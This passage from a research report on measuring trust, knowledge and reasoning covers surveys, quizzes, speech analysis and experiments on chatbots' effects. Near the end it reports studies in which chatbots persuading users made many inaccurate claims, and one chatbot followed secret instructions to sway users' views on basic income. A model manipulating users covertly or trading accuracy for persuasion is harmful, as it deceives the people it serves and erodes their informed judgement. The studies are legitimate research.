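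Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of how a model answers a single question. If a model refuses half the time, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so the method works better for averages over many questions. Automated questions from a blank account also miss personalised answers. Researchers could create accounts with different histories, such as a retired farmer's and a student's, though they would have to guess which histories are typical.

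Despite these limits, regular probing seems worth funding early, because answers can't be recovered if nobody records them at the time. Most of the other measurements in this section can be improved later by going back to old articles or posts.

### Weighting errors by use

People ask some types of questions far more often than others, so evaluators measuring an AI system's error rate should weight each type by how often people ask it rather than count all test questions equally. To judge whether AI makes people better or worse informed, they also need the error rate of whatever people would have used instead.

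Here is an invented example:

| Type of question | Share of use | Chatbot's errors | Source it replaces | That source's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health | 50% | 8% | Social media videos | 20% |
| Background facts | 40% | 3% | Web search | 4% |
| Breaking news | 10% | 30% | News websites | 5% |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | **8.2%** | | **12.1%** |

A test limited to breaking news would show an error rate of 30%, which is a good reason for people to get their breaking news elsewhere. But these users receive fewer errors overall than before, mainly because the chatbot has replaced inaccurate health videos.

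The conclusion depends on what the chatbot replaced, even though the chatbot's own accuracy stays the same. If the same people would otherwise have asked a pharmacist who is wrong 4% of the time, the total for the old sources would be 4.1%, and the chatbot would have doubled the errors they received.

Data on which sources chatbots replace are hard to get, because AI companies know what people ask but not what they would have done otherwise. Researchers could pay a random sample of adults to share their chatbot questions for a week and say where else they would have looked. They could then put those questions to both the chatbot and the alternative source, and have people who don't know which source gave each answer check them for accuracy. Some questions will have no alternative source, because the person wouldn't have asked anyone. These need to be reported separately, since a correct answer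 is a gain and a wrong one may be a new error.

The weights could also reflect the stakes, since a wrong answer about voter eligibility does more damage than a wrong date for a battle. These measures cover only what people receive, not whether they believe it.

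## How can public trust, knowledge and reasoning be measured?

People can receive accurate information and still disbelieve it, forget it or draw the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers therefore have to study people as well as content, mostly through surveys, quizzes and records of public debate.

### Trust in the news

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) summarises a yearly online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, mostly countries. Respondents say how far they agree that "you can trust most news most of the time". In 2026, 37% agreed, down from 40% in each of the previous three years and the lowest share since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. In the United States it fell five percentage points to 25%.

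The wording affects what the figure means. Someone who completely trusts two newspapers and nothing else should disagree with the statement, and so should someone who trusts no source. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as news, and many now include posts from strangers.

The Reuters Institute suggests several causes for the fall in trust in news. People are also losing trust in governments and other institutions, and prominent politicians attack journalists. People also get more of their news from social media, and only 22% trust the news they see there, so average trust can fall even if nobody changes their mind about any source.

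This last explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the latest drop. The share of people whose main news source is social media or video networks rose from 22% to 30% in five years. If those who switched trusted their new sources 30 percentage points less than their old ones, average trust would have fallen by about 2.4 points over the five years (8% of people times 30 points). It actually fell by three points in one year. The Reuters Institute thinks growing concern about the information environment as a whole more likely explains this year's drop. In the five countries where trust fell most, trust in news overall dropped much further than trust in any individual outlet.

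Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, but Press Gazette reports that it stayed at 6% in the United States. Americans' use of chatbots for news therefore can't explain much of the fall in trust there. AI may have contributed in other ways, such as through fake videos in people's feeds. Only 20% of respondents worldwide trust chatbots' answers, and only 6% do in the United Kingdom.

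A fall in trust in the news could be justified. One newspaper might lose its readers' trust because it publishes unchecked AI-written articles, and another because a politician keeps calling its careful reporters liars. A survey of trust could give both papers the same result.

### Discernment and bias

Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. To measure it, researchers show people a mixture of true and false items and ask which ones they believe. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of each:

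| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True items believed | 80% | 70% |
| False items believed | 50% | 30% |
| **All items believed** | 65% | 50% |
| **Discernment** | 30 points | 40 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Bias (c) | −0.42 | 0 |

Belief in the news overall has fallen by 15 points, which a trust survey would probably show as a decline in trust. But belief in false items has fallen a lot and belief in true ones only a little, so people's discernment has improved.

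The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar operators who had to tell aircraft from noise. The theory assumes that each item seems more or less plausible to a person, that true items seem more plausible on average, and that the person believes whatever exceeds a personal threshold. V-Dem's model of its experts has a similar structure. Sensitivity is the distance between the average plausibility of true and false items, and bias is the position of the threshold:

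> d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)
>
> c = −½ × [z(share of true items believed) + z(share of false items believed)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52. A positive c means a person tends to disbelieve things, and a negative c means they tend to believe them. In the example, people began with a tendency to believe and ended with none.

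Sensitivity (d′) and discernment, the difference in percentage points, can give different results. Someone who believes 99% of true items and 89% of false ones has a discernment of 10 points, as does someone who believes 55% and 45%. But d′ is 1.10 for the first person and 0.25 for the second, because moving from 89% to 99% takes a much larger shift on a bell curve than moving from 45% to 55%. Since d′ assumes that plausibility follows bell curves, researchers should also publish the two percentages.

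Discernment can improve while people's beliefs become less accurate. Half of the items in the example were false, but suppose that only 10% of the items people see in real life are false. They would then judge 77% of items correctly in the first year (80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones) but only 70% in the second, because they would reject more of the true items, which make up most of what they see.

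With these figures, the second year is better only if more than a third of what people see is false. That would be a very high share. Even on TikTok, Science Feedback estimated it at a quarter for posts on five contentious topics. Campaigns that warn people about AI fakes could therefore raise discernment and still leave people with less accurate beliefs.

### Comparing trust with reliability

Trust can also be set against reliability, one source at a time. Suppose fact-checkers assess a random sample of claims from four sources without knowing which source each claim came from, and a survey asks who trusts each source:

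| Source | Claims that were correct | Trusted by, first year | Trusted by, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | 95% | 60% | 58% |
| Chatbot | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Tabloid | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Popular video channel | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **Average** | | 40% | 37% |

Average trust in the four sources falls from 40% to 37%, as it did in the Reuters Institute's survey. In the first year, people trust the two more reliable sources no more than the other two, and trust in each pair averages 40%. In the second year, trust averages 49% for the more reliable pair and 25% for the less reliable pair. Trust matches reliability better in the second year, but the overall average shows only the decline.

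Such a table shows whether trust goes to the right sources, but not whether people trust them too much or too little, because the share of people who trust a source can't be compared directly with the share of its claims that are correct. Researchers could make the two comparable by asking people how many of a source's claims they think are correct. Suppose people guess that a chatbot gets 80 of 100 health questions right and 80 of 100 questions about breaking news, while the actual figures are 92 and 70. Their average guess of 80 is close to the actual average of 81, so their trust looks almost perfectly calibrated, but they trust the chatbot too little on health and too much on news. Researchers should therefore ask about particular uses of AI and repeat the accuracy checks whenever the leading models change.

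Behaviour is another sign of trust. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original source. A more informative measure would be whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones, because checking is most useful when an answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers could measure this by giving volunteers a chatbot that makes known errors and telling them about the errors afterwards.

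The Reuters Institute also asks about individual outlets, so much of the survey data for news organisations already exists, but accuracy checks on the same outlets are missing. Outlets also change. When two well-known radio stations in Colombia merged during this year's survey, the Reuters Institute had to ask 1,000 people there again about their trust in news brands.

### Quizzes on what people know

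Surveys of political knowledge have traditionally used fixed questions, such as "Name the three branches of government". This makes the results easy to compare over time. However, the questions mostly test what people learned at school, so people can answer them well even if they have not followed the news for years.

When a survey tests people's knowledge of recent events, the result depends on which events the researchers choose. *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024) cites an older American survey in which 65% of people recalled a presidential trip to Europe but only 14% recalled a debate in Congress about health insurance.

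Angelucci and Prat therefore used a set procedure to choose the stories. Each week, three journalists picked the five most important of roughly 80 Reuters reports on US politics. At the end of the month, they agreed on the top three about the federal government. The journalists invented some plausible false stories, and others came from the fact-checking site Snopes. The choice was still subjective, but readers know whose judgement it reflects.

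Eleven of these surveys ran between June 2019 and March 2022, with about 15,000 participants in total. Each quiz presented three true and three false statements, and participants had 60 seconds to pick the three true ones. Anyone who got all three right earned a dollar. A person who guessed would get all three right one time in 20.

From the answers, Angelucci and Prat estimated how strongly people believed each story. In slightly simplified form, their model is

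> log-odds that a person thinks a story is true = γ × θ × δ^t + partisan fit + error

Here θ is the person's discernment, and γ measures how easy the story is to recognise and is usually positive for true stories and negative for false ones. Memory fades by a factor δ for each of the t months since the story appeared. Partisan fit is positive if the story flatters the person's side.

An estimated 82% of people would pick the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false story, but only 47% would give odds of at least nine to one in favour of the true story. Another 3% would give the same odds in favour of the false one, and the remaining half are less certain. People were about two percentage points more likely to pick a true story that flattered their party than one that didn't. Differences by age, education, income, sex and ethnicity added up to 18 points.

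Because everyone has to pick exactly three statements, people who doubt everything gain no advantage. The format therefore measures discernment without mixing in bias, so a society could become far more suspicious of all news without any change in its results.

The design would need many stories to produce a reliable trend, and adding stories would help more than adding participants. The share of people who picked a true story ranged from 36% to 97% across stories, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With three new stories a month, or 36 a year, chance variation in the stories used would give each year's average a typical error of about 2.5 points. Two years would have to differ by about seven points before the change could be distinguished from chance, however many people took part.

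### The OECD's Truth Quest

*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) is probably the best starting point for comparing countries. In January and February 2024, 40,765 people in 21 countries each judged whether 28 short posts on a simulated social media site were true or false. The posts came from a pool of 66 claims about health, the environment and international affairs. Most of the claims came from fact-checkers' databases, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 12 of them.

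People judged 60% of claims correctly, including 56% of true claims and 61% of false ones. They therefore believed 56% of true claims and 39% of false ones, a discernment of 17 points. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling true from false, and a c of about 0.06, which means they had a very slight tendency to disbelieve.

People who felt confident that they could spot false content scored 61%, and those who didn't scored 60%. Lesher and colleagues conclude that it is doubtful whether surveys of people's own impressions are reliable in this area. That is a problem for the Epistemic Vulnerability index, which relies entirely on such impressions.

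Another weakness is that the overall score may reward answering "false" to everything. There were five types of false claim, from satire to propaganda, and one type of true claim. The published averages are consistent with the six types counting equally, which would mean five in six claims were false. Someone who answered "false" every time would then have scored 83%, far above the 66% scored by Finland, the top country.

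The scoring affects some of the comparisons between countries. Japan's overall score was 62%, slightly above average. But Japanese respondents recognised only 51% of the true claims, which implies that they believed about 36% of the false ones. Their discernment, the difference between those two figures, was about 15 points, no better than average. Finland's was about 24 points, so its good result doesn't depend on the scoring.

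The same weakness makes one of the survey's best-known findings harder to interpret. People who trusted news on social media a lot scored 54%, and those who trusted it little or not at all scored 62%. Distrustful people may be better judges, or they may just answer "false" more often. The test had so many false claims that answering "false" 12 percentage points more often, to true and false claims alike, would raise a person's score by eight points. The OECD could check by publishing each group's results separately for true and false claims.

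Respondents found the AI-written claims easier to judge than the human-written ones. They correctly identified 63% of GPT-4's true claims and 74% of its disinformation. Since newer models write far more convincingly, these results are useful mainly as a baseline.

Lesher and colleagues also tested how people react to an AI label by attaching one to true claims that humans had written. Among people who thought AI would improve their lives, 59% judged the labelled claim true, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The two groups had the same overall scores, so the difference seems to come from their attitude to the label rather than their ability to judge claims.

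### A test with search engines and chatbots inside

The OECD's PISA tests will include an assessment of media and AI literacy in 2029. PISA 2029 as a whole will cover more than 90 countries and economies, according to ACER, the Australian organisation that will run it. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the assessment in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*.

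Some tasks will be short, such as deciding whether an image is an advertisement or whether AI made it, and explaining why. In longer tasks, students will work in a simulated environment. For example, a chat message might ask them to assess a news story on a website, and they could run searches and open other pages to see who is behind it. The test can record what students do as well as their final answers. The simulation is closer to everyday life than a list of claims to mark as true or false.

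The draft divides the test into five competences. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recommend spending a quarter of the test time on "analyse and evaluate" and another quarter on "create", which includes tasks such as making memes. The rest would go to using digital tools, collaborating, and acting ethically and responsibly. A country's total score could therefore rise because its teenagers got better at editing videos. The results for "analyse and evaluate" would be much more useful than the total as a measure of collective epistemics.

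PISA may also never repeat the test, since it usually changes its special subject each round. If the OECD did repeat it, it would have to decide whether to update the simulated chatbot. Updating it would make the test more realistic but the scores less comparable with the first round's.

### Should people be allowed to ask AI?

The 60-second limit in Angelucci and Prat's quizzes made it hard to look up the answers. Today a participant could photograph the screen and have a chatbot judge all six statements in time. Researchers can try to prevent this, for example by testing people in person, but they should first decide what they want to measure.

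A quiz taken without help measures what people remember, which matters in conversation, at the polling station and when AI systems fail or someone tampers with them. If help is allowed, the quiz measures what people can find out when they try, but the scores also depend partly on the AI system. If everyone copied the same chatbot's answers, the scores would measure only the chatbot's accuracy.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of their participants to each version, and get these results:

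| Correct answers | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 60% | 55% |
| With any tools they like | 75% | 85% |

Whether people's everyday judgements have improved depends on how often they check claims. If they check one claim in ten, their accuracy falls from 61.5% in the first year to 58% in the second. If they check half, it rises from 67.5% to 70%. Accuracy is the same in both years if they check one claim in three.

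A third group could show how often people check claims in practice. Its members could use a chatbot, but would lose a little of their reward each time, to mimic the effort of checking in daily life. Researchers could then see whether people ask for help with the claims they would otherwise get wrong. The size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary, so researchers would do better to combine this test with records of what volunteers look up in a normal week.

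### Scoring the quality of an argument

People can know the facts without reasoning well about them. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Angelucci said that Americans largely agree on what is true but "draw completely different conclusions from that". Some of those differences come from people's values, so researchers have to look at the arguments people give for their conclusions rather than treat disagreement alone as evidence of bad reasoning.

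The best-known method for measuring the quality of debate is the Discourse Quality Index, which the political scientist Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003. Coders read a debate speech by speech and separately score whether each speaker can talk without interruption, appeals to the common good, shows respect for other groups and for counterarguments, and proposes compromises.

Justification is scored from 0 to 3. In a debate about a town's water, a councillor who only demands new pipes gets a 0. One who adds that lead is dangerous, without connecting this to the pipes, gets a 1. One who explains that the old pipes release lead into the water, and that new ones would stop it, gets a 2. One who also gives a second complete argument, such as that repairs will soon cost more than replacement, gets a 3. V-Dem's experts answer a similar question about a whole country and year, whereas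 here anyone can check the score against the speech.

Coders don't judge whether the reasons are true, so a councillor who gave two elaborate arguments based on invented figures would still get a 3. Coding by hand is also slow, so researchers have mostly applied the index to selected debates. Language models could score many more debates, but researchers would need to compare a sample of the models' scores with those of trained coders every year.

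### A century and a half of speeches in Congress

Automated methods can cover far more text if they measure something simpler. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, analysed about eight million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They wanted to know how far politicians rely on evidence-based language, which refers to facts and data, and how far on intuition-based language, which refers to feelings and personal beliefs. The method has four steps:

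1. They compiled 49 words for evidence, such as "fact" and "proof", and 35 for intuition, such as "guess" and "believe".
2. They trained a program on the speeches to represent every word as a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. They averaged the embeddings of each word list and of each speech, and calculated how similar the speech was to each list.
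4. After adjusting for length and putting both similarities on a common scale, they subtracted one from the other.

> evidence-minus-intuition score = similarity to evidence words − similarity to intuition words

The score rose from the 1940s, peaked in 1975–76 and has since fallen to the lowest level in the series. A straight line accounts for 93% of the variation since the peak. Both parties' scores fell together for most of that time, but Republicans' scores dropped much further in 2021–22. Aroyehun and colleagues found a similar trend when they gave every topic equal weight, so a change in what Congress debates is unlikely to explain the decline. They also found that the meanings of the words had been fairly stable.

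To validate the score, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024) had 156 people rate 592 excerpts. They report in a preprint that the score agreed with the raters reasonably well, with an "area under the curve" of 0.79. This means that a random excerpt people considered evidence-based has a higher score than a random one they considered intuition-based 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was above 0.9 for most decades from 1959 to 2008 but only 0.74 for the years from 2019, when the score is lowest. Each decade had only about 40 excerpts, so some of this variation is chance.

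The intuition word list includes "lie", "fake news", "propaganda", "mislead" and "dishonest". A senator will use some of these words whether carefully exposing a lie or dismissing an accurate report. Part of the decline may therefore reflect more accusations of dishonesty rather than less use of evidence. Separate word lists for accusations and intuition would help to test this.

A high score also doesn't mean that a speech is accurate, since false statistics count as evidence-based language too. Aroyehun and colleagues say they study how politicians express the pursuit of truth, not whether their statements are true. To measure what politicians claim, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*. They used a language model to find claims in congressional speeches that reject mainstream climate science.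 This method can identify false claims in evidence-based language, but only on a subject where researchers have already established what is true.

In a follow-up paper, *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) extended the method to several other countries and added ratings from three language models. Agreement with the human raters improved to 0.825. Within each country, the yearly scores correlated with V-Dem's deliberative democracy index at between 0.36 and 0.59, so the two seem to measure related things, but neither could replace the other. For the United States, the correlation was 0.38, meaning the two measures share only about 15% of their variation.

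### From politicians to the public

Speeches in Congress are weak evidence about how the public reasons. Party leaders influence who gets to speak, and members have had more reason to perform for voters at home since the House began televising its debates in 1979. A politician may use less evidence because voters have stopped asking for it, or because ten-second clips work better without it. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026) connects the decline in politicians' use of evidence to populism, in which people judge honesty by how sincere a speaker seems rather than by how accurate the claim is.

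The setting also affects how the same people speak. Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress*, found that members who used more evidence-based language in Congress also did so on Twitter, but scores on Twitter were lower overall. If politicians moved more of their arguments to social media, the public could hear less evidence-based language even if scores in each place stayed the same.

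Congressional speeches are still a useful record of what leaders offer the public, and the long series shows that the decline began decades before chatbots. To measure how the public reasons, researchers need people's own words. In one established method, which Joseph Cappella, Vincent Price and Lilach Nir called "argument repertoire", people give the reasons for their opinion and then the reasons why somebody might disagree, and coders count the relevant ones.

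Suppose residents of the town give an average of 2.5 reasons for their own view of the water plan and 1.2 for the opposing view. If the averages five years later are 3.5 and 0.6, people have become better at defending their opinions and worse at understanding their opponents. A combined count of reasons would show only an improvement, from 3.7 to 4.1.

### How alike people's arguments are

These answers could also show whether people are starting to think alike. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different main reasons for their view. To calculate it, square the share of people who give each reason, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. Here are invented results for residents who want new pipes:

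| Main reason | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Children's health | 40% | 70% |
| Lower repair costs | 30% | 20% |
| Fairness to poorer districts | 20% | 5% |
| House prices | 10% | 5% |
| **Chance that two people differ** | 70% | 47% |

Support for the pipes may have stayed at 60% throughout, so an ordinary opinion poll would have shown no change. Researchers should calculate the measure separately for supporters and opponents, because a town divided into two equal camps has plenty of disagreement even if everybody in each camp repeats a single argument.

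As in the simulated research community, less variety isn't necessarily bad, since residents may have learned how serious the health risk is. Researchers could test this by checking whether the reasons that disappeared were weaker than the ones that spread.

For large collections of text, researchers usually measure the distance between embeddings instead of coding reasons by hand. This takes less work, but the distances can reflect differences in wording rather than in ideas. If everyone used the same chatbot to polish their letters to the council, the letters would sound more alike even if people's reasons were as varied as before.

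Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from scientific publishing. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

The difference is small, and AI may not have caused it. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who already worked on such topics may have been the first to adopt it. Hao and colleagues also included decades of older machine learning, and they measured which topics scientists study rather than what they conclude. Chatbots could affect the variety of ordinary people's arguments quite differently.

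A yearly survey with an open question about people's reasons would provide more direct evidence, as long as respondents write the answers themselves. Researchers should keep the full text, because nobody knows in advance which reasons will disappear.

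## How can AI's effect be separated from other causes?

At a Carnegie Endowment workshop, sixteen researchers and investigators discussed how to measure the changes that generative AI causes. Lai and colleagues published the results in January 2025, along with their review of 86 publications. Nine of these claimed to measure an impact, but all nine were one-off surveys or experiments, for instance on whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work, so they couldn't show whether a society had changed.

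The participants agreed that any serious study would have to answer four questions:

- How can researchers tell that AI produced a piece of content?
- What was the situation before, so that there is a baseline for comparison?
- Is the system controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else influences the outcome, and how can the study account for it?

Researchers can partly correct for the mistakes AI detectors make, but missing baseline data is harder to make up for. To find out whether AI-written fakes are eroding trust in science, researchers would need to know how common unreliable papers were before such fakes existed and what the public thought of science at the time.

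Hospitals are relatively easy to study because they can record which diagnoses involved AI and what happened to the patients. Evacuations are harder to study. Researchers can count the people who stayed after an evacuation order, but some never received it and others couldn't afford to leave. Some may have believed false information online, which may or may not have come from AI.

### Why a trend after 2022 isn't enough

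Comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 does not by itself separate AI's effect from other causes. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) makes this comparison for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 before the release to 157,187 after it, and the paper attributes the decline in activity to ChatGPT.

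Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023). A simple before-and-after comparison includes the continuation of that decline in its estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

Many things besides AI can change a national measure of knowledge or trust. Wars, elections, rising prices and changes in how platforms rank news could all have raised or lowered it since 2022.

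The usual method is to compare people who were exposed to the suspected cause with people who weren't. More than a billion people now use AI, so few groups have no contact with it, and those few are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

### Who counts as exposed?

Parikh and colleagues borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure is the AI in people's surroundings, which reaches them whether or not they use it. A resident of the town who has never opened a chatbot may still read a council leaflet that AI drafted or hear a neighbour repeat ChatGPT's answer about lead pipes. Most pollution stays near its source, but a single model update can change what people encounter in many countries at once.

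Comparing AI users with non-users misses any effect AI has on both groups. The groups also differ in other ways, such as education. In an American survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

Suppose these two groups each made up half of a society, the graduates answered 70% of quiz questions correctly and the others 50%, and AI had no effect on anyone. AI users would still score about 64% and non-users about 57%, because a larger share of AI users are graduates.

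Surveys also need to measure more than whether someone uses AI. Parikh and colleagues suggest recording people's access, which tools they use, how often, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. Otherwise, someone who uses a chatbot to check surprising claims would count as equally exposed as someone who has it write every letter. People misjudge their own digital habits, so researchers could check survey answers against app records from volunteers. Ambient exposure, meaning contact with AI's output other than through one's own use, needs separate measures, such as the share of local news articles that AI helped to write.

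Even with good measures, most studies can now only compare more AI with less. These comparisons are still useful, but they don't show what society would be like without AI.

### Experiments on knowledge and persuasion

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign access to AI at random, so the groups are similar on average from the start. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to research two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics before and after the research.

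Doing research increased people's discernment. In the statistical model, the gain was 0.26 units, and it was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine. Participants with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those with a search engine.

The title's "as effectively" is slightly too strong. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 would be negligible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The experiment makes it unlikely that they were useless or much worse.

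Chatbots can do more harm when somebody instructs them to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models given only a basic instruction to persuade.

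The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had about six, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

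The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When told to make up information, one model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. In nine trials, dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). If conspiracy beliefs follow a bell curve, that would move an average person to about the 33rd percentile of belief.

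### What happens in ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments had a conversation because researchers paid them to. Velez and colleagues studied how much persuasion happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot platform, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups for eight weeks.

One of three groups used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

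| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention. This low exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was only 0.068. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a long discussion.

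The comparison slightly favours the overt conversation, because researchers measured its effect immediately. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of the initial effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

These results show why researchers need to know how often persuasive conversations happen as well as how much effect they have. If 1% of voters had a conversation that moved support among them by 21 points, total support would change by only about 0.2 points. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But the experiment covers only one issue, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to persuade, which might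 work better than giving it secret instructions.

Another field experiment found benefits. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial that *The Washington Post* ran with 37,561 readers in autumn 2024. All of them could search the newspaper's archive, but for 10,922 of them an AI-written answer with links also appeared above the usual results.

Readers with AI answers took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics, so they had more in common with other readers. They also spread their attention more widely, equivalent to an equal split among 5.6 topics, compared with 4.6 for readers without AI answers.

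These gains depend on counting every AI answer on the screen as information the reader took in. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, 35% of readers with AI answers saw something on the widely read topics, compared with 37% of readers without them. The two groups also did not clearly differ in how concentrated individual readers' attention was. The experiment measured which topics the answers covered, but not whether the answers were accurate or whether anyone remembered them.

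### Natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly withhold AI from a country, but companies and governments sometimes create similar differences for other reasons. Such a "natural experiment" can take several forms:

- A company launches a feature in some countries or languages months before others.
- A chatbot stops working for a few hours, and researchers check whether people ask more questions elsewhere.
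- A government blocks a service, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.
- Speakers of some languages have little access. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, for example, though people could get round this.

A chatbot outage helps show what chatbots have replaced. But an outage of a few hours can't reveal slow effects such as the loss of a skill, because people don't regain skills that quickly. Bans and staggered launches last longer, but their timing may not be random. A company may launch first where it expects the most demand, and a government may ban a chatbot because it is already worried about false information.

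Everyday differences in exposure to AI are even less like an experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, and 8% of visits to pages with one. The researchers warn that they can't say whether the summaries caused the difference. Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, which people could have answered without clicking anyway.

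### Difference-in-differences: an example

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to analyse a natural experiment. Suppose a chatbot launches at the end of 2022 in one of two neighbouring regions, and a survey each summer measures the share of questions about public affairs that adults answer correctly.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the chatbot | 64% | 62% | 57% | −5 points |
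| Region without it | 61% | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| **Difference** | 3 points | 2 points | −1 point | **−3 points** |

Knowledge fell by five points in the region with the chatbot. It also fell by two points in the other region, where the chatbot can't have been the direct cause. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −3 points.

This estimate rests on the "parallel trends" assumption that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but figures from earlier years are some evidence. The gap had already narrowed by one point between 2021 and 2022. If it would have kept narrowing at that rate without the chatbot, the chatbot's effect was only −2 points.

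This method works only if nothing else affected just one region at the same time, such as the closure of its main newspaper. The survey must also have reached similar people each year, and the chatbot must not have affected the region without it. If knowledge scores there fell by one point because people read AI-written articles from the other region, the method would understate the harm by one point.

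### Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used this method on Stack Overflow. They compared it with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was bad at advanced mathematics in early 2023, and with a Russian and a Chinese site for programmers. Relative to these four, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% after ChatGPT's release, and the estimated effect reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

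The researchers allowed each site its own straight-line trend, so a continuation of Stack Overflow's steady decline can't explain the result. Posts also received about as many positive and negative votes as before, which suggests that ChatGPT did not replace only the worst questions. But the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow at that time. The Russian site is also an imperfect comparison because Russia was at war.

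A later study of Reddit gives more reason for caution. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities for factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. It counted posts from December to May before and after ChatGPT's release, so that seasonal changes would cancel out. The advice communities gained about 5% relative to the hobby communities. That gain could be due to chance, but the 95% interval excludes a relative decline larger than 3.4%.

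Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT didn't exist, so its true effect was zero. Such "placebo" tests can reveal that groups were already diverging. Communities for casual curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, appeared to lose 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, with a p-value of 0.002. The average estimate for the placebo dates was also a loss of about 18%. Without those tests, the result would have looked like strong evidence that ChatGPT had replaced human answers.

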